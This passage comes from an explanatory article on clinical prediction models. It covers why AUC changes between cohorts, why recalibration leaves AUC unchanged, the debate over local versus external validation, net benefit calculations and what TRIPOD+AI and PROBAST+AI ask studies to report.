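| Case-mix only | Keep the model and report the AUC expected in that cohort (the model-based AUC) | Unchanged |
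| Prevalence only | Update the intercept | Unchanged |
| Weaker or different predictor effects | Re-estimate the coefficients or add predictors | Can rise |
| Selection of patients with usable data | Limit the claim to patients like those included | Unknown for everyone else |

When the cause is a difference in measurement, the best remedy is to measure as the original study did, even if a better method exists. Van Calster and colleagues point out that stricter measurement in a validation study can make a model perform worse, because its coefficients were estimated from cruder measurements.

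Correcting for weaker predictor effects takes more than changing the intercept. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes two dementia models whose low predictions were still too low and high predictions still too high after researchers refitted the intercept. The developers had used a younger cohort, and the associations of body mass index and cholesterol with dementia vary with age. Re-estimating the coefficients in older people could help, but the resulting model would need its own correction for optimism and validation.

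A selected sample is a poor basis for updating the model. In the earlier scan example, refitting the model to the scanned patients would give everyone a predicted risk of 30%, although the true risk across the hospital is 5% for patients with a normal marker.

### Why recalibration can't change the AUC

Recalibration replaces each linear predictor, LP, with a + b × LP. Updating the intercept changes only a and leaves b at 1. The proof that neither step affects the AUC takes two lines:

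1. If b > 0, then a + b × LPᵢ > a + b × LPⱼ exactly when LPᵢ > LPⱼ, and ties remain ties.
2. Every pair of patients therefore keeps its score of 1, ½ or 0, and so the average score, which is the AUC, stays the same.

In the earlier frailty example, adding 0.56 to every linear predictor corrects the predicted risks at the new hospital but leaves the AUC at 0.70.

The proof requires the same a and b for every patient. If a team adds 0.5 only for patients with kidney disease, or gives each hospital its own intercept and then pools the patients, some pairs of patients can change order. So if a paper reports a higher AUC after "recalibration", the recalibration must have involved more than applying the same shift and stretch to every patient.

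A single slope can also change predictions that need little correction. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested had a calibration slope of 0.72, but its errors were concentrated in predictions above 20%. Multiplying every linear predictor by 0.72 would alter the lower predictions, which were already about right. A flexible curve could correct only the high risks, and it too would leave the AUC unchanged as long as it always rises.

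### Should every hospital recalibrate?

*Calibration* (2019), an often-cited opinion article, makes the usual recommendation to consider updating a model whose predictions prove poorly calibrated in a new setting. Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, which is adjusting a model mathematically without considering why its predictions were wrong.

Their main example is an imaginary model of cancer recurrence, built at hospital A and recalibrated at hospital B because pathologists there grade tumours differently. If hospital B's grading is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original for most other hospitals. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even at hospital B.

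Researchers found that the Framingham heart disease model overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and recalibrated it without discussing the reason. Researchers studying prostate biopsies did look for a reason when the effect of family history differed between datasets. In research studies, every participant is asked about family history, and mild cancers in distant relatives count, while clinicians tend to record only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. Family history should therefore have a larger coefficient in a model that uses clinic records. Other hospitals can apply that finding without collecting new data, but they can't do that with an unexplained local intercept.

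The objection to recalibrating the model is strongest when the problem lies in the new data. In van Os and colleagues' Dutch study, diagnosis codes alone identified fewer than half of the events. Recalibrating the model to events identified this way would cut the average predicted risk by more than half, although patients' actual risk had not changed.

Finding a cause can take months, and patients get wrong predictions in the meantime. By 2011, EuroSCORE was predicting more than twice as many deaths after heart surgery as occurred. A surgeon advising patients needed a lower estimate of the risk, regardless of whether outcomes had improved because of better anaesthesia, better surgery or something else.

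The two positions are closer than they seem, because *Calibration* asks validators to consider updating, and Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once a team has investigated, even if it only partly understands the cause. A reasonable first step is to check definitions, recording and selection, which is fairly quick. If those match and the predictions are still clearly miscalibrated, the hospital can apply a provisional intercept, record the place and period it came from, and keep looking for the cause.

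### One external validation or repeated local ones?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that good results in one or two of them can't guarantee good results elsewhere. This applies especially to models whose inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care. For example, they question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

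Under one proposal, a hospital first tests the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, in which staff don't see the predictions, and fine-tunes it on the data collected during that time.

Swaminathan and colleagues reply that this is impractical for most hospitals. They cite about 5,000 American hospitals with intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds. That figure comes from a 1992 survey, but the difficulty is real. A unit with 400 admissions a year and a sepsis incidence of 5% would need five years to collect 100 cases, and an AUC of 0.75 would then still be uncertain by nearly 0.06 in either direction. Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both papers, so the two sides of the dispute overlap.

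Later evidence supports parts of each argument. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model follows the local approach, because each hospital tunes it on its own patients. Even so, Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could therefore miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts, and it would learn this only by testing the threshold locally.

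It took a comparison of four health systems to show that the AUC was lower at tertiary centres. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2, but Wong and colleagues knew of no earlier multicentre validation. If hospitals don't publish their local tests, others can't use the results to explain a difference in AUC.

Repeated validation also becomes harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the outcome, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Alerts can also raise the AUC. Sepsis-3 depends partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their AUCs, although the incidence of sepsis didn't change after the new model was introduced. Testing the model before launch, with its predictions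 hidden from staff, avoids both problems.

More recent articles mostly keep both external and local validation. *From bedside to bench* still considers external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, and says that researchers must repeat it as populations and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* says the testing required should depend on where the model will be used. Local and silent testing may be enough for a model that one hospital will use, while a model meant for many hospitals needs testing across them. That seems the better rule, because a local test can show whether a model works at one hospital but rarely shows why its AUC differs from the one in the original study.

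### When a lower AUC still leaves a useful model

Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful", because the AUC ignores the consequences of wrong decisions. Net benefit includes them. It requires a threshold t, the predicted risk at which doctors would treat:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)] / number of patients

At a threshold t of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one necessary treatment. Doctors and patients should set the threshold. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%.

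The table applies a 10% threshold to the made-up comorbidity example, in which the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.76 although every prediction was correct.

| Per 1,000 patients | Original cohort, 30% comorbid | New cohort, 80% comorbid |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, with the outcome | 56 of 74 | 149 of 164 |
| Treated, without the outcome | 187 of 926 | 491 of 836 |
| Net benefit of using the model | 56 − 187/9 = 35 | 149 − 491/9 = 94 |
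| Net benefit of treating everyone | −29 | 71 |
| Net benefit of treating no one | 0 | 0 |
| Model's advantage over the better alternative | 35 | 23 |

The model's net benefit is higher in the new cohort mainly because more patients there have the outcome. The last row is the fairer measure, and it shows that the model is less valuable than before but still worth using. An advantage of 23 is equivalent to avoiding unnecessary treatment for 207 patients in every 1,000 without missing anyone who needs it. With a threshold of 5%, the advantage in the new cohort would be only 7, because nearly all the comorbid patients would qualify for treatment.

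A real model can also have a higher AUC at a site where it is less useful. Version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.85 in Oregon and 0.92 at MetroHealth. If nine false alarms again cancel out one detected case, the net benefit calculated from Wong and colleagues' figures is about 26 per 1,000 encounters in Oregon and 6 at MetroHealth, where sepsis was much rarer. Both net benefits leave out the sepsis cases that the study excluded.

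An imperfectly calibrated model can still be useful. Riley and colleagues' heart attack model had a calibration slope of 0.72 but still did better than treating everyone or no one at every threshold below 44%. Their breast cancer recurrence model, however, was no better than treating everyone when the threshold was below 38%.

### What both studies should report

A later team can explain a gap in AUC only if the original study and the validation study both report enough detail. Two guidelines cover much of that detail. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for reviewers judging such studies, 18 of them about the evaluation of a model's performance.

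| What to report | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor | No item | No question |
| Prevalence | Numbers with and without the outcome | Only indirectly, through sample size |
| Table of comorbidities and other characteristics | Key characteristics, and a comparison of important predictors with the development data | Whether the participants are representative |
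| Flow of exclusions | Flow of participants and reasons for omitting data | Whether exclusions and missing data were handled suitably |
| Outcome definition and the code that applies it | Definition and timing, and whether the analysis code is available | Whether the definition was suitable and the same for all participants |
| Confidence intervals | Required | Only indirectly, through sample size |
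| AUC in subgroups | Required for key subgroups, with sociodemographic groups as the example | No separate question |

The most important omission is the spread of the linear predictor. Riley and colleagues recommend reporting its distribution in addition to what the earlier TRIPOD guideline required, and they report it for the heart attack model. The mean was −1.74 among patients who died and −3.65 among survivors, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.36. If the values in both groups were normally distributed, the AUC would be Φ(1.91/√(1.79² + 1.36²)) = 0.80, close to the actual 0.81. A later team can therefore learn most of what it needs to know about the spread of patients' scores from these four numbers. Van Calster and colleagues' guidance on performance measures makes a similar recommendation, listing a plot of predicted risks by outcome among the essentials.

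TRIPOD+AI also has no item for comorbidities that the model doesn't use, for the outcomes of excluded patients or for the AUC expected from the new case-mix. Under the guideline, authors should describe any recalibration and its results, but the checklist has no item for why the model needed it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely papers follow the checklist, but a paper could get full marks without explaining an AUC gap.

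Moons and colleagues define bias as systematic error in a model's estimated performance for the target population. Two studies with a low risk of bias can therefore report very different AUCs, because each AUC can be accurate for its own study's patients. A good PROBAST+AI rating makes some explanations for a gap less likely, such as poor handling of missing data, but it can't show whether case-mix explains the rest.

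### A model paragraph

The paragraph below reports the AUC gap in the comorbidity example. The cohort sizes (5,000 patients each) and the details of the exclusions are made up.

> The model's AUC was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.78) in our cohort and 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) in the original study, which found negligible optimism. The difference was 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12). We used the original outcome definition and provide our code. We excluded 250 of 5,250 eligible patients because they had no blood results. The outcome occurred in 17% of those excluded and 16.4% of those included. In our cohort, 80% of patients had the comorbidity and 16.4% had the outcome, compared with 30% and 7.4% in the original study. The linear predictor had a mean of −2.07 and a standard deviation of 1.29, compared with −3.37 and 1.41 originally. Calibration-in-the-large was 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08) and the calibration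 slope was 1.00 (0.90 to 1.10). The model-based AUC was 0.76, so the difference in recorded case-mix accounts for the whole gap, and we found no sign of misfit. As in the original study, the AUC was 0.70 both in patients with the comorbidity and in those without it. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 94 per 1,000 patients, compared with 71 for treating everyone. We therefore recommend using the model unchanged for similar patients at this threshold. Our findings do not apply to patients without blood results.
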